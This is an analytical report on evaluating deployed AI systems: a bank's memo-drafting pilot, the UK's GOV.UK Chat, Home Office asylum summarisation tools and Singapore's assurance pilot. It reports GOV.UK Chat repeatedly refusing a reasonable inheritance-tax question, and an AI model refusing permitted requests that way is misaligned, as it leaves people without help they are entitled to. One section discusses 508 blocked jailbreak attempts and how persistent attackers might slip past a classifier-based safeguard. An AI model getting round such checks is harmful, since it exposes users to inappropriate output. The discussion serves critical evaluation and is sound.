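With equal weights, Llama leads Gemini by 2.59 to 2.45 because of its stronger guidance recall. A bank that worries more about unsupported statements could give more weight to hallucinations and citations, where Gemini is better. Ali and colleagues report that Gemini then leads by 2.62 to 2.37.

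The reversal is much weaker than those figures suggest. The published weights are 0.30 for hallucinations, 0.25 for citation precision and 0.15 for each of the other four metrics. They add up to 1.15 instead of 1 and don't produce the published scores. If the bank scales them all down in proportion to total 1, the models tie at 2.40. If it keeps the first two weights and divides the remaining 0.45 equally among the other four metrics, Gemini wins by 2.38 to 2.31.

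The ranking could also change because the samples are small. If Gemini's true guidance recall were 87%, the top of the interval for 100 items, it would rank first by 2.67 to 2.59 even with equal weights. Fixing the weights before seeing the results, as Ali and colleagues recommend, stops a bank from choosing weights that favour the model it already prefers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the scores.

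### Ten rewritten procedures

The bank has about 30,000 internal procedures. In the second pilot, two versions of an AI system rewrote some of them in a standard format. The people responsible for ten procedures then estimated how long they would need to finish each rewrite, and how long the whole rewrite would have taken by hand.

Each document would take an estimated 27.4 hours on average to write by hand. Finishing a draft from the first version would take 10.9 hours on average, according to the figures for each document, although Ali and colleagues report 10.6. Finishing a draft from the second version would take 2.9 hours, 89% less than writing by hand. However, the 2.9-hour average covers only seven of the ten documents, because three had no second draft. Those seven would have taken an estimated average of 25.0 hours by hand, so the reduction for the same documents is 88%.

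Nobody timed this work. Every estimate for the manual job is 17, 25 or 33 hours, which suggests that people chose between rough bands from memory. The improvement between the two versions is more believable because the estimate fell for all seven documents. The estimate for the procedure on Regulation E, a US rule on consumers' electronic payments, fell from 24 hours to 8.

The larger gap is that nobody assessed whether the rewrites were faithful to the originals. One of the ten procedures covers incidents involving vulnerable adults, and if a rewrite drops a step from it, the harm could easily outweigh the hours saved. The pilot measured effort, so it can't show that the use can be governed.

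### The catch rate decides what reaches the loan decision

The 1.6% hallucination rate is per sentence, so the risk for a whole memo is higher. If errors are independent, the chance that a 60-sentence memo contains at least one unsupported sentence is 1 − 0.984^60, or about 62%. At Llama's rate of 3.2%, the chance is about 86%.

Errors may well cluster, for instance when the search finds the wrong filing. If they came in groups of four at the same overall rate, only about one Gemini memo in five would have any, but those would each have several. An unsupported sentence isn't always false, and many won't affect the loan. Still, an analyst who assumes a typical draft has no unsupported sentences would often be wrong.

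How many of these sentences survive depends on the catch rate. Ali and colleagues estimate the residual error rate as:

residual error rate ≈ hallucination rate × (1 − catch rate)

The table applies this to a memo of 60 sentences, again assuming independent errors.

| Catch rate | Gemini memos with an unsupported sentence after review | Llama memos with an unsupported sentence after review |
|---|---|---|
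| 0% | 62% | 86% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 70% | 25% | 44% |
| 90% | 9% | 17% |

Using Llama with analysts who catch 90% of errors would leave fewer flawed memos than using Gemini with analysts who catch 70%. The review process can therefore matter more than the choice of model. The pilot measured only the models, not the analysts' catch rate, so the bank doesn't know which row of the table applies.

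Ali and colleagues suspect that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in better drafts. If so, a better model may not reduce the risk. For example, if the hallucination rate halved from 3.2% to 1.6% but the catch rate fell from 70% to 40%, the residual rate would stay at 0.96%.

The bank plans to measure the catch rate with planted errors, but a small study would give an imprecise estimate. If analysts found 35 of 50 planted errors, the confidence interval for the catch rate would be 56% to 81%, and between 17% and 34% of Gemini memos would still contain an unsupported sentence after review. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, because an analyst will probably notice the wrong company name but may miss a cash-flow figure from the wrong year.

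Ali and colleagues calculate expected losses by multiplying the residual error rate by the number of tasks a year and the loss per error. This understates the losses, because the rate is per sentence and a task is a whole memo. For 1,000 memos and a 70% catch rate, their formula gives about 5 uncaught errors with Gemini, but the 60,000 sentences in those memos would contain about 288. A bank has to count sentences, or measure errors per memo, before it compares the expected losses with the hours saved.

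### What bank supervisors require

Ali and colleagues want banks to also use the results as evidence for their supervisors. They match each document to existing rules, including the EU AI Act and SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk from 2011. The reference to SR 11-7 is out of date because the US banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

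Banks must therefore rely on their own risk management to choose controls for a memo-drafting system. SR 26-2 doesn't require them to validate such a system before use or to measure a catch rate. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The agencies plan to request information on generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

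Examiners have nonetheless begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and AI agents. It calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order.

The OCC's framework (2026) links the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure, much as EnterpriseVal does. But its example of a lower-risk use is a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance". A credit memo is an internal draft, and it also informs a decision about a large loan, so an examiner could treat it as lower-risk or higher-risk. Ali and colleagues warn against testing a system less because it "only drafts". The OCC's framework is not binding on banks, according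 to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But it suggests what examiners may ask about, including rare failures that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

In the UK, the main text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024. Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the statement applies only to banks with approval to use internal models for their capital requirements, but the PRA expects all banks to manage the risks of their models.

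SS1/23 applies regardless of the technology, and the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News. In October 2025 the PRA (2025) met 21 firms to discuss how to apply it to AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls it a live expectation "with enforcement bite" and lists no new AI-specific rules from the PRA. A UK bank therefore has less room than an American one to argue that model-risk rules don't cover its memo-drafting system. The details may change because the PRA has revised the statement. In August 2026 the online rulebook's entry for *Model risk management principles for banks* carried a notice that the new version was not yet on the site.

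Because SS1/23 consists of principles, a bank still has to decide how many unsupported sentences are too many. Ali and colleagues predict that similar banks working independently would choose similar thresholds, and they propose to test this by giving several institutions the same invented tasks. If the prediction holds, a bank could compare its limits with its peers', and a threshold that lets a memo omit almost half of its key points would be easier to challenge.

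## The UK government tests a public information chatbot

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the UK government's website GOV.UK, developed GOV.UK Chat to answer questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services. The chatbot searches about 80,000 pages of official guidance, writes an answer from what it finds and links to the pages it used. No official reads the answer before it reaches the public, whereas the bank's analysts can correct a draft before anyone relies on it. A person who acts on a wrong answer can lose money, even though the chatbot doesn't decide anyone's tax or benefits.

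### From prototype to launch

GDS admitted users in stages and changed the configuration between them.

| Stage | Users | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2023 | A dozen, then 1,000 invited | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136, who asked 23,838 questions | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at the start |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641, who asked 2,670 questions | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
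| Soft launch, from 26 March 2026 | Over 7,800 by mid-May, who asked over 15,000 questions | Anthropic's Claude |

The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested the prototype in five short phases and reviewed the data after each one before starting the next (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). The first three phases were internal, and colleagues from across government tried to break the system. A dozen users then tried it with good results, so GDS invited 1,000. Nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful. However, experts who checked a sample of answers found that they were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. There were also a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

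The Government Digital Service continued testing because later evaluations showed accuracy improving, but it limited the next trial to business users. Its *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes linking to the chatbot from selected business pages and having experts at HMRC, the tax authority, score answers. This web pilot showed that some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question.

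The app pilot tested a revised version on all topics. The Government Digital Service (GDS) capped it at 2,000 users and four weeks, and completed its data protection and security assessments the month before, according to the chatbot's official transparency record, GDS's *DSIT*. In December 2025, GDS announced in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* that the two pilots justified a public release. It published the pilots' results the following March and opened the chatbot to app users ten days later, without publicity, to watch how people used it. The official launch followed on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

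The government often cites the pilots' combined total of 26,000 questions, but nine in ten came from the web pilot, which began with a different company's models and ran before GDS made important changes. The app pilot was closer to what the public now uses. Its users joined through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying unfinished apps, so it didn't include people with Android phones. The soft launch was the first test with the app's ordinary users.

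### How errors led to changes

The Government Digital Service (GDS) judged each version on the six criteria it set out in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The failures in the last column are invented examples.

| Criterion | What a good answer does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Follows the pages that the search found | Adds a rule from the model's training |
| Relevance and answer rate | Addresses the question, or declines it if it is out of scope | Explains child benefit to someone asking about childcare |
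| Factual accuracy | Matches GOV.UK on every fact | Gives last year's deadline |
| Factual completeness | Includes every necessary detail | Leaves out an income limit |
| Reliability | Stays consistent | Gives two people different answers to the same question |
| Reputational safety | Avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | Insults a minister |

Each change was supposed to improve at least one criterion without harming the others. This is difficult because a more cautious chatbot makes fewer mistakes but also turns away more people it could have helped.

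GDS measured these qualities with three kinds of evaluation. Automated evaluation ran test questions after each change, and language models graded the answers against ideal ones. This was quick enough to guide daily work, although GDS didn't publish how closely the models' grades agreed with experts'. In manual evaluation, security specialists attacked the system, and experts read real conversations and found problems that no test covered. Live monitoring automatically flags possible problems in current use for a person to review.

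Several errors led GDS to change the chatbot. The prototype had failed on some questions because the relevant page was too long, so GDS began splitting pages at their headings. By October 2025 this had turned about 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 passages. GDS also adjusted the search to favour current, authoritative guidance over pages that merely resembled the question.

A router now uses a model to select one of a fixed set of response types for each message, because a greeting, a request for advice and a question about passports need different responses. If a question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it. GDS added this feature after seeing people go without answers in the web pilot.

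Other checks run before and after the model writes an answer. Software rejects messages that contain an email address, phone number or card number, and a language model checks for attempts to misuse the system. Once the answer is written, a model is called again to check it against a list of rules, such as those against political rhetoric or illegal advice, according to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*.

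These checks can also block reasonable questions. When a writer at the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the chatbot repeatedly refused to answer, even when the writer reworded the question. On the third attempt, it explained that its answer might have been unclear or misleading, or might have amounted to professional advice.

### What 90% accuracy covers

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Experts and automated tools graded the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions.

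The 90% accuracy figure probably covers only the questions the chatbot answered. It answered 88% of in-scope questions, so accuracy across all of them could reach 90% only if the graders counted some refusals as accurate. If both figures describe the same set of questions, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) received an accurate answer, about 9% received an inaccurate one and 12% received none. The inaccurate answers are more worrying than the missing ones, since someone who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

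Refusals also make the rise from 76% hard to interpret. Suppose an early version answers 100 questions and gets 76 right. A later version declines 16 of the questions the first one got wrong and answers the rest as before. Its accuracy is now 76 out of 84, or 90%. It misleads fewer people, but it gives no more correct answers. GDS didn't publish the early answer rate with these results. It was probably below 88%, given the problems in the web pilot, so the real improvement is likely to be larger than in this example.

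It is also unclear whether the 76% and 90% figures come from the same questions and grading. GDS could settle this by running an old version and the current one on the same questions, then having experts grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

Sampling error is a smaller concern here than in the bank's pilot. Reviewers scored 1,084 question-answer pairs from the web pilot and the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot. If the 90% comes from the second group, its 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%. The results for individual topics are much less certain. If the questions were spread evenly across the app's 11 topic areas, each would have about 120, and a 90% score would have an interval of 83% to 94%. GDS published no breakdown by topic, so the average could hide a weak result on tax, where mistakes are expensive.

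GDS also didn't publish an acceptance threshold before the results. It reported that the scores were in line with industry benchmarks and higher than those of widely used consumer assistants on government questions. Those comparisons help someone choose between chatbots, but they don't show that 9 inaccurate answers in 100 are tolerable. GDS may have set a limit internally, but it announced the public release three months before it published the accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

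### Why 508 blocked attacks prove little about the next one

During the pilots, users made 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot, meaning to trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. The safeguards blocked all of them. If the attempts were independent and came from typical users, the true success rate could be as high as 0.6%, using the formula for error-free test results.

Unlike a typical user, however, a determined attacker may keep trying after a failure. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, which is compatible with 508 failures, someone who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from each refusal and borrow methods that worked on other chatbots.

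The count may leave out successful attacks. GDS didn't explain how it identified the 508 attempts, and one of its safeguards is a model that labels each question as a jailbreak attempt or not. If GDS counted only the questions this model flagged, any attack that got past it would be missing from the total, and the success rate would be zero by definition. Staff reading the conversations might have found some of the attacks the model missed.

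Specialist testing is better evidence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, and those who ran a separate security check both found the chatbot resilient overall, but warned that nobody could guarantee to stop every attack. AISI belongs to the same government department as the Government Digital Service (GDS), so its test was not fully independent. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), GDS acknowledged encountering jailbreaks during internal testing.

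People who ask ordinary questions are very unlikely to see the results of a jailbreak, and are much more likely to get a wrong answer about tax.

### A partial answer can be costly

GDS explains that inaccurate answers often cover some parts of the question and miss others. But the missing part may be the one that matters.

Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes one such exchange, which The Times reported. Someone asked what would happen to their tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot answered that they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. But a parent loses eligibility if their expected adjusted net income is over £100,000. A salary of exactly £100,000 might be fine, but a little savings interest could take the parent over the limit.

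Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, told the same newspaper that the chatbot gave misleading answers to tax questions and appeared to give advice, particularly about childcare. The government maintained that the responses to his questions were appropriate, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, found similar problems when it asked the chatbot a range of common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises a thorough answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said that no capital gains tax would arise. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large bill. The chatbot also said that someone with a £33,000 pension didn't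 need to repay their winter fuel payment. That is wrong if other income takes them over £35,000, which the chatbot mentioned only later in its answer.

LITRG found accuracy below 90%, but it tested only tax questions, and its sample was small and of unstated size. Its results therefore can't disprove the overall figure. They do show that some of the chatbot's errors are serious and occur on questions many people might ask.

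Some omissions may come from the sources rather than the model. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the chatbot uses general guidance but not HMRC's manuals. An answer can therefore reflect its sources accurately and still miss a detailed rule.

The last safeguard is the user, whom the transparency record describes under "human review" as checking the linked pages. But someone who has just read that no tax is due has little reason to open the link, and users who don't already know the rule would struggle to spot an omission. GDS reported that users appreciated the links, but not how many followed them or how often they found a mistake. It could measure the catch rate for members of the public with planted errors, as the bank plans to do for its own reviewers.

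User satisfaction is a poor substitute for that test. In the app survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023, when the experts judged its answers not accurate enough. The app survey had only 45 responses and the two groups of users were different, so the comparison could have missed a real change. But the similar ratings are no evidence that users noticed the improvement in accuracy, and they may not notice errors either.

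If an error gets through, the user usually bears the consequences. Which? points out that people remain responsible for their tax and could face a penalty after following a wrong answer. HMRC may be bound by its incorrect advice in some cases, but only if it was reasonable to rely on that advice. The chatbot repeatedly warns users to check the guidance, which makes it harder to argue that relying on its answer was reasonable.

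### The decision to launch and the first weeks of use

The government's main argument for launching was that people could get help faster. According to its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. People in the pilots also said it saved them time. However, the transparency record rates it as faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only comparable to the site's existing search. Its clearer advantage is that it can combine information from several pages in one answer.

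Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". None of the research methods GDS listed for the pilots tested human advisers, so they don't support this claim. An adviser can ask about a caller's other income before answering. The chatbot can ask users to clarify an ambiguous question, but it has no access to their records.

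A better argument is that people will ask a chatbot anyway. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, tested general-purpose models on more than 22,000 invented questions about public services. The models were usually accurate, but some answers were badly wrong. For example, one small model answered that users needed a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. A chatbot that uses only official guidance and links to it could be safer than these general-purpose models, even if it makes mistakes.

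The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported "the same level of performance" in the soft launch as in the recent pilot, but gave no accuracy figure. National Technology News took this to mean that accuracy matched the 90% benchmark. If it did, and the answer rate was still 88%, the chatbot would have given about 1,300 inaccurate answers to the first 15,000 questions over seven weeks, or about 660 if only half of the questions were in scope.

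Many of those errors may have been harmless. To find out, the Government Digital Service (GDS) would need to grade a random sample of live answers by how much harm each mistake could do, and publish the results for tax and benefits separately. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the chatbot as experimental and the risk of inaccuracy as small and unavoidable.

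## The Home Office tests AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims in the UK, uses AI to summarise asylum interviews. It doesn't tell asylum seekers that it uses AI, and they don't see the summaries, whereas people who use GOV.UK Chat see its answers, including the wrong ones.

Home Office caseworkers have two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search uses the ministry's policy notes to answer questions about conditions in the claimant's country. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. Open Rights Group (ORG) is a digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, so its conclusions need some caution, but the report draws on ministers' letters, parliamentary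 answers and freedom of information responses.

### Where the tools enter a decision

Caseworkers use the policy search before an interview and again when they write the decision. They use the summary when they return to the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Neither tool decides a claim. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) stated that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide.

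A summary can still influence what a caseworker looks for in that evidence. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, which at least give the reader something to check. Suppose a claimant says on page 8 that police detained her after a protest, and on page 41 that they later came back and threatened her brother. A summary that mentions only the detention would still seem complete. To notice the omission, the caseworker would have to remember the threat or find it in the transcript, and the summaries in the pilot gave no page references.

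The claimant would spot the gap immediately, but Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants can correct only the interview record, not the summary.

Many caseworkers conducted the interview themselves, so they can check the summary against their own memory, as doctors can when checking AI-written notes. In a survey for the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), 73% of 252 caseworkers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. But memories fade, and caseworkers who left the job typically did so after about 11 months, so some claims pass to a colleague who has only the file.

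### The pilot

The Home Office piloted the summaries in two decision-making units, for eight weeks from May 2024 and another eight from September. In the first round, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with AI summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less, or 32%, reviewing each transcript. This implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The caseworkers reported their own times, and the ministry chose units that were available rather than representative. With only 15 people in each comparison group, a few slow readers could have changed the result noticeably.

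After the first round, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey. Most (77%) felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% (probably six people) were "not fully confident" in the summaries.

The policy search had its own pilot in two other units, with 50 users and a comparison group of 30. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Of the 39 who answered a survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately.

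To see whether the tools affected decisions, reviewers used Calibre, the ministry's quality assurance system, to check a sample from each group. They upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the summaries "did not impact on decision quality". The evidence for this is weak. The ministry didn't publish the size of the sample, and even a review of all 429 logged cases would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if roughly half of the decisions were good.

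Calibre's figures are also unreliable. For the year to October 2025, the Chief Inspector calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%. Inspectors couldn't reconcile the two.

### What removing the faulty summaries did to the results

During the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary.

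In the pilot, a specialist approved the summaries before caseworkers used them. This protected claimants, but it meant that the pilot tested a different configuration from the one the Home Office later rolled out.

The 23-minute saving doesn't include the time specialists spent checking the summaries. To find omissions, a specialist has to know what is in the transcript, and caseworkers without the tool spent about 72 minutes reviewing one. A specialist who worked twice as fast would still need about 36 minutes, which is more than the summary saved. Keeping the specialists' checks, the pilot's main safeguard, would therefore probably cancel out the time saving.

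The results on decision quality have a similar problem, because the worst summaries could not affect any decisions. The pilot also could not show how many faulty summaries caseworkers would catch by themselves. The ministry could have measured this safely by planting errors in summaries of closed cases.

Unlike the other figures, the 9% figure should have been a reasonable first estimate of the error rate in live use, because specialists measured it on everything the tool produced, before they removed anything.

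### What the live checks found

The policy search reached all caseworkers in July 2025, and the summaries followed on 27 April 2026. A week before that launch, Norris answered a question about the tools' error rates by citing the 9% figure from the pilot. Another MP asked how the ministry would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. In an answer that appeared on 28 April, the day after the launch, Norris named no check that would happen before use and said that the arrangements for ongoing evaluation were still "being set out".

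Home Office experts then checked a sample of summaries between April and July. Illingworth, who examined one of the ministry's disclosures directly, reports that 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed. Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that ORG gives two failure rates, 22% from the first review and 15% (30 of 203) from the second.

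ORG also estimates that the experts checked only 0.3% of summaries. The figure is rough because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. ORG assumed one for each of about 70,000 cases over four months, but the tool was live for only about three of those months, which would make the share closer to 0.4%.

The small share of summaries checked has little effect on the precision of the estimated error rate. That precision depends mainly on how many randomly chosen summaries the experts check, and 203 give a 95% interval of 17% to 28% whether the total is 10,000 or 70,000. The small share matters much more for protection against errors, because a specialist checked every summary in the pilot, whereas more than 99% now probably go unchecked.

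The 22% failure rate has other weaknesses. 45 summaries failed and 139 passed, but another 19 have no published result. The rate would be 24% without those 19, or 32% if they all failed. The reviewers also seem to disagree often. If all 45 failures went to the second review, it overturned at least 15 of them. The Home Office would need to measure how well its reviewers agree before relying on either rate.

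### The two checks counted errors differently

| | Pilot | Live checks |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them | 203 |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| An important omission | Enough for removal | Lowers the relevance score, which cannot fail a summary by itself |
| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |

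The live rule is more lenient than the pilot's about omissions. A summary that leaves out the threat to the claimant's brother could pass if the reviewer still finds it useful and consistent. But the live rule is stricter about helpfulness, since an accurate summary can fail for being unhelpful. Under the pilot's rule, the live summaries might therefore have had a higher or lower failure rate than 22%.

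Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the pilot and the first live review. If specialists checked about 334 summaries in the pilot, the 95% interval for the pilot's 9% would be roughly 6% to 13%, below the live review's 17% to 28%. The evidence for a real increase is weaker if the true live figure is 15%, because its interval of 11% to 20% overlaps with the pilot's.

The cases may also have become harder when the tool spread beyond two units, or the ministry may have changed the prompt. As with the versions of GOV.UK Chat, graders could distinguish between these explanations by scoring old and new summaries on the same form without knowing which are which.

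Caseworkers' reports are little help. Illingworth says the feedback inbox for bad summaries received seven reports in four months. If the tool produced even 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, there would have been 1,500 to report, so caseworkers either didn't notice most of the faults or didn't report them.

### The dispute over law and procedure

In March 2026 Open Rights Group (ORG), a campaign group, published legal advice it had commissioned from three barristers. EIN reported that they concluded parts of the Home Office's use of AI were likely to be unlawful, particularly where claimants don't know about it. ORG says the possible breaches include failing to consider equality, as public bodies must, and breaking data protection law if claimants have no chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data.

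Norris replied that the ministry has never given claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI has not changed this. The Home Office had reported in 2025 that it had assessed both tools and that they complied with the equality duty. Another minister, Tapp (2026), said in the answer *Asylum* that the ministry was updating those assessments and intended to publish them.

ORG also objects that the Home Office didn't apply the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, the government's guidance on using AI safely, effectively and securely. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by an ORG campaigner and a colleague at SOAS University of London, reports that the Home Office confirmed this and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots ended two months before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but both rollouts came after it, so the timing doesn't explain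 why the Home Office still hadn't applied it.

Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms, although GOV.UK Chat does. The Home Office says it began development before registration became mandatory and is completing the records retrospectively. It has also refused to publish the prompts. In June the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information law, ruled that the ministry was entitled to withhold information about the pilot evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

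The main disagreement is about how much protection caseworkers provide. The Home Office stresses that trained caseworkers make every decision and cannot use the tools in isolation. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers don't have to verify the AI's output against the original source. Both can be right, because a caseworker can read a transcript without checking the summary against it. The Home Office's routine quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered all the documents, but not whether the summary was accurate.

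Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead of the transcript, though someone who already knows the outline of a case may also read the transcript faster. The pilot didn't measure how much of the transcript people read. Caseworkers are also under pressure to hurry. In the Chief Inspector's survey, 84% of them believed that senior managers put quantity before quality.

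ORG doubts that the tools have made the system faster. EIN reports that since April 2026 the average monthly number of initial decisions has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. Saving 23 minutes per transcript therefore doesn't guarantee quicker decisions. These figures aren't evidence that the tools slow anyone down, because staffing and the mix of cases could also explain the changes.

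The Home Office has rejected an independent audit for now because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", but it has promised to publish updated evaluations. The Chief Inspector has asked ORG for more information while choosing next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### When the Home Office should have assessed the tools again

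The first reason for a new assessment arose before the summaries went live, when the specialists' check of every summary ended. Ali and colleagues propose a rule for banks that any such change in configuration requires a new evaluation. The Home Office had also recommended fixing the limitations found in the pilot before a full rollout. A small trial on closed cases, without the specialists' check, would have shown what caseworkers do with a faulty summary.

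The live failures were the next reason, and the ministry could have seen the problem before it reached 203 checks. If the true failure rate were 9%, there would be about a 0.4% chance of 11 or more failures in the first 50 checks. With a rule set in advance, the ministry could have paused the tool at that point, or at least brought back the specialists' check while experts looked for the cause. But the published evaluation set no error rate for pausing or stopping a rollout.

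The pilot is still reasonable evidence that caseworkers can use approved summaries and probably save some time with them, but it no longer supports an error rate of 9%. Until the Home Office grades old and new summaries on the same form, the live results are the better guide because they come from the current version and current cases.

The policy search also needs a new assessment, even though there is no error rate from live use to raise concern. The Chief Inspector found that its "effectiveness and reliability were varied", but EIN reports that Anna Turley, then the responsible minister, confirmed in August that testing had stopped. Conditions in a country can change within days, so an answer that was right in the pilot may now be wrong even if the software hasn't changed.

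## Singapore pairs 17 organisations with outside testers

The Home Office tested its asylum tools itself and has so far rejected an independent audit. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, by contrast, specialist firms tested AI systems that they had neither built nor deployed. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran the pilot from February to May 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

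The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and a tool that drafts emails to wealthy bank clients. The pilot's ground rules, listed in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), required testers to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it. Five of the deployers were software suppliers that intended their products for other organisations, so those tests could not cover the eventual customer's staff.

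Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users, so the pilot was rarely a test before first use. People reviewed the outputs in 12 cases, which limited the harm an undiscovered fault could do. The pilot could not use data from live use, which should have been a source of realistic test cases.

IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how companies test, so they didn't ask to see the scores. The pilot therefore produced no pass rate, and the two case studies below give no scores or acceptance thresholds.

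### Colonoscopy reports at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, built a system on a version of Anthropic's Claude to summarise colonoscopy reports and the accompanying laboratory reports. The system extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should have the next colonoscopy under US guidelines. A wrong recommendation could bring a patient back years too late. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the hospital hoped to expand the system without having a person verify every summary, so it needed automated grading it could trust.

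Until then it had used an off-the-shelf score for summary quality. Such a score may give every claim the same weight, although a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless. SoftServe, a consulting firm, added narrower checks and ran them on about 100 anonymised past reports, for which the hospital's experts had supplied the right answers. Ordinary code compared:

- each extracted fact with the experts' version
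- the system's recommendation with the experts' recommendation
- the system's recommendation with the one that the guidelines imply for the facts it had extracted

The scores are confidential, but one published result is that the system sometimes made the right recommendation even though it had a fact wrong. Several findings can each call for an early return, so a system that misreads a polyp's size may still pick the right date because of the tissue type. A test of the recommendation alone would count this as a success, but the same mistake could harm a patient whose only warning sign is the polyp's size. Testing inside the pipeline as well as at its output helps catch such mistakes.

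The checks had faults. SoftServe's code left out some edge cases in the guidelines, and the team planned to search for contradictions in the experts' answers but didn't. The case study also reports that extracting one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. But the reference answers also came from one-at-a-time extraction, so that method may have scored higher only because it was compared with answers produced the same way.

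If the system got each of a report's eight facts right 98% of the time and errors were independent, it would get all eight right in only 85% of reports. The team concluded that 100 reports were too few to capture the variety in real ones, and mentioned 1,000 as a future target.

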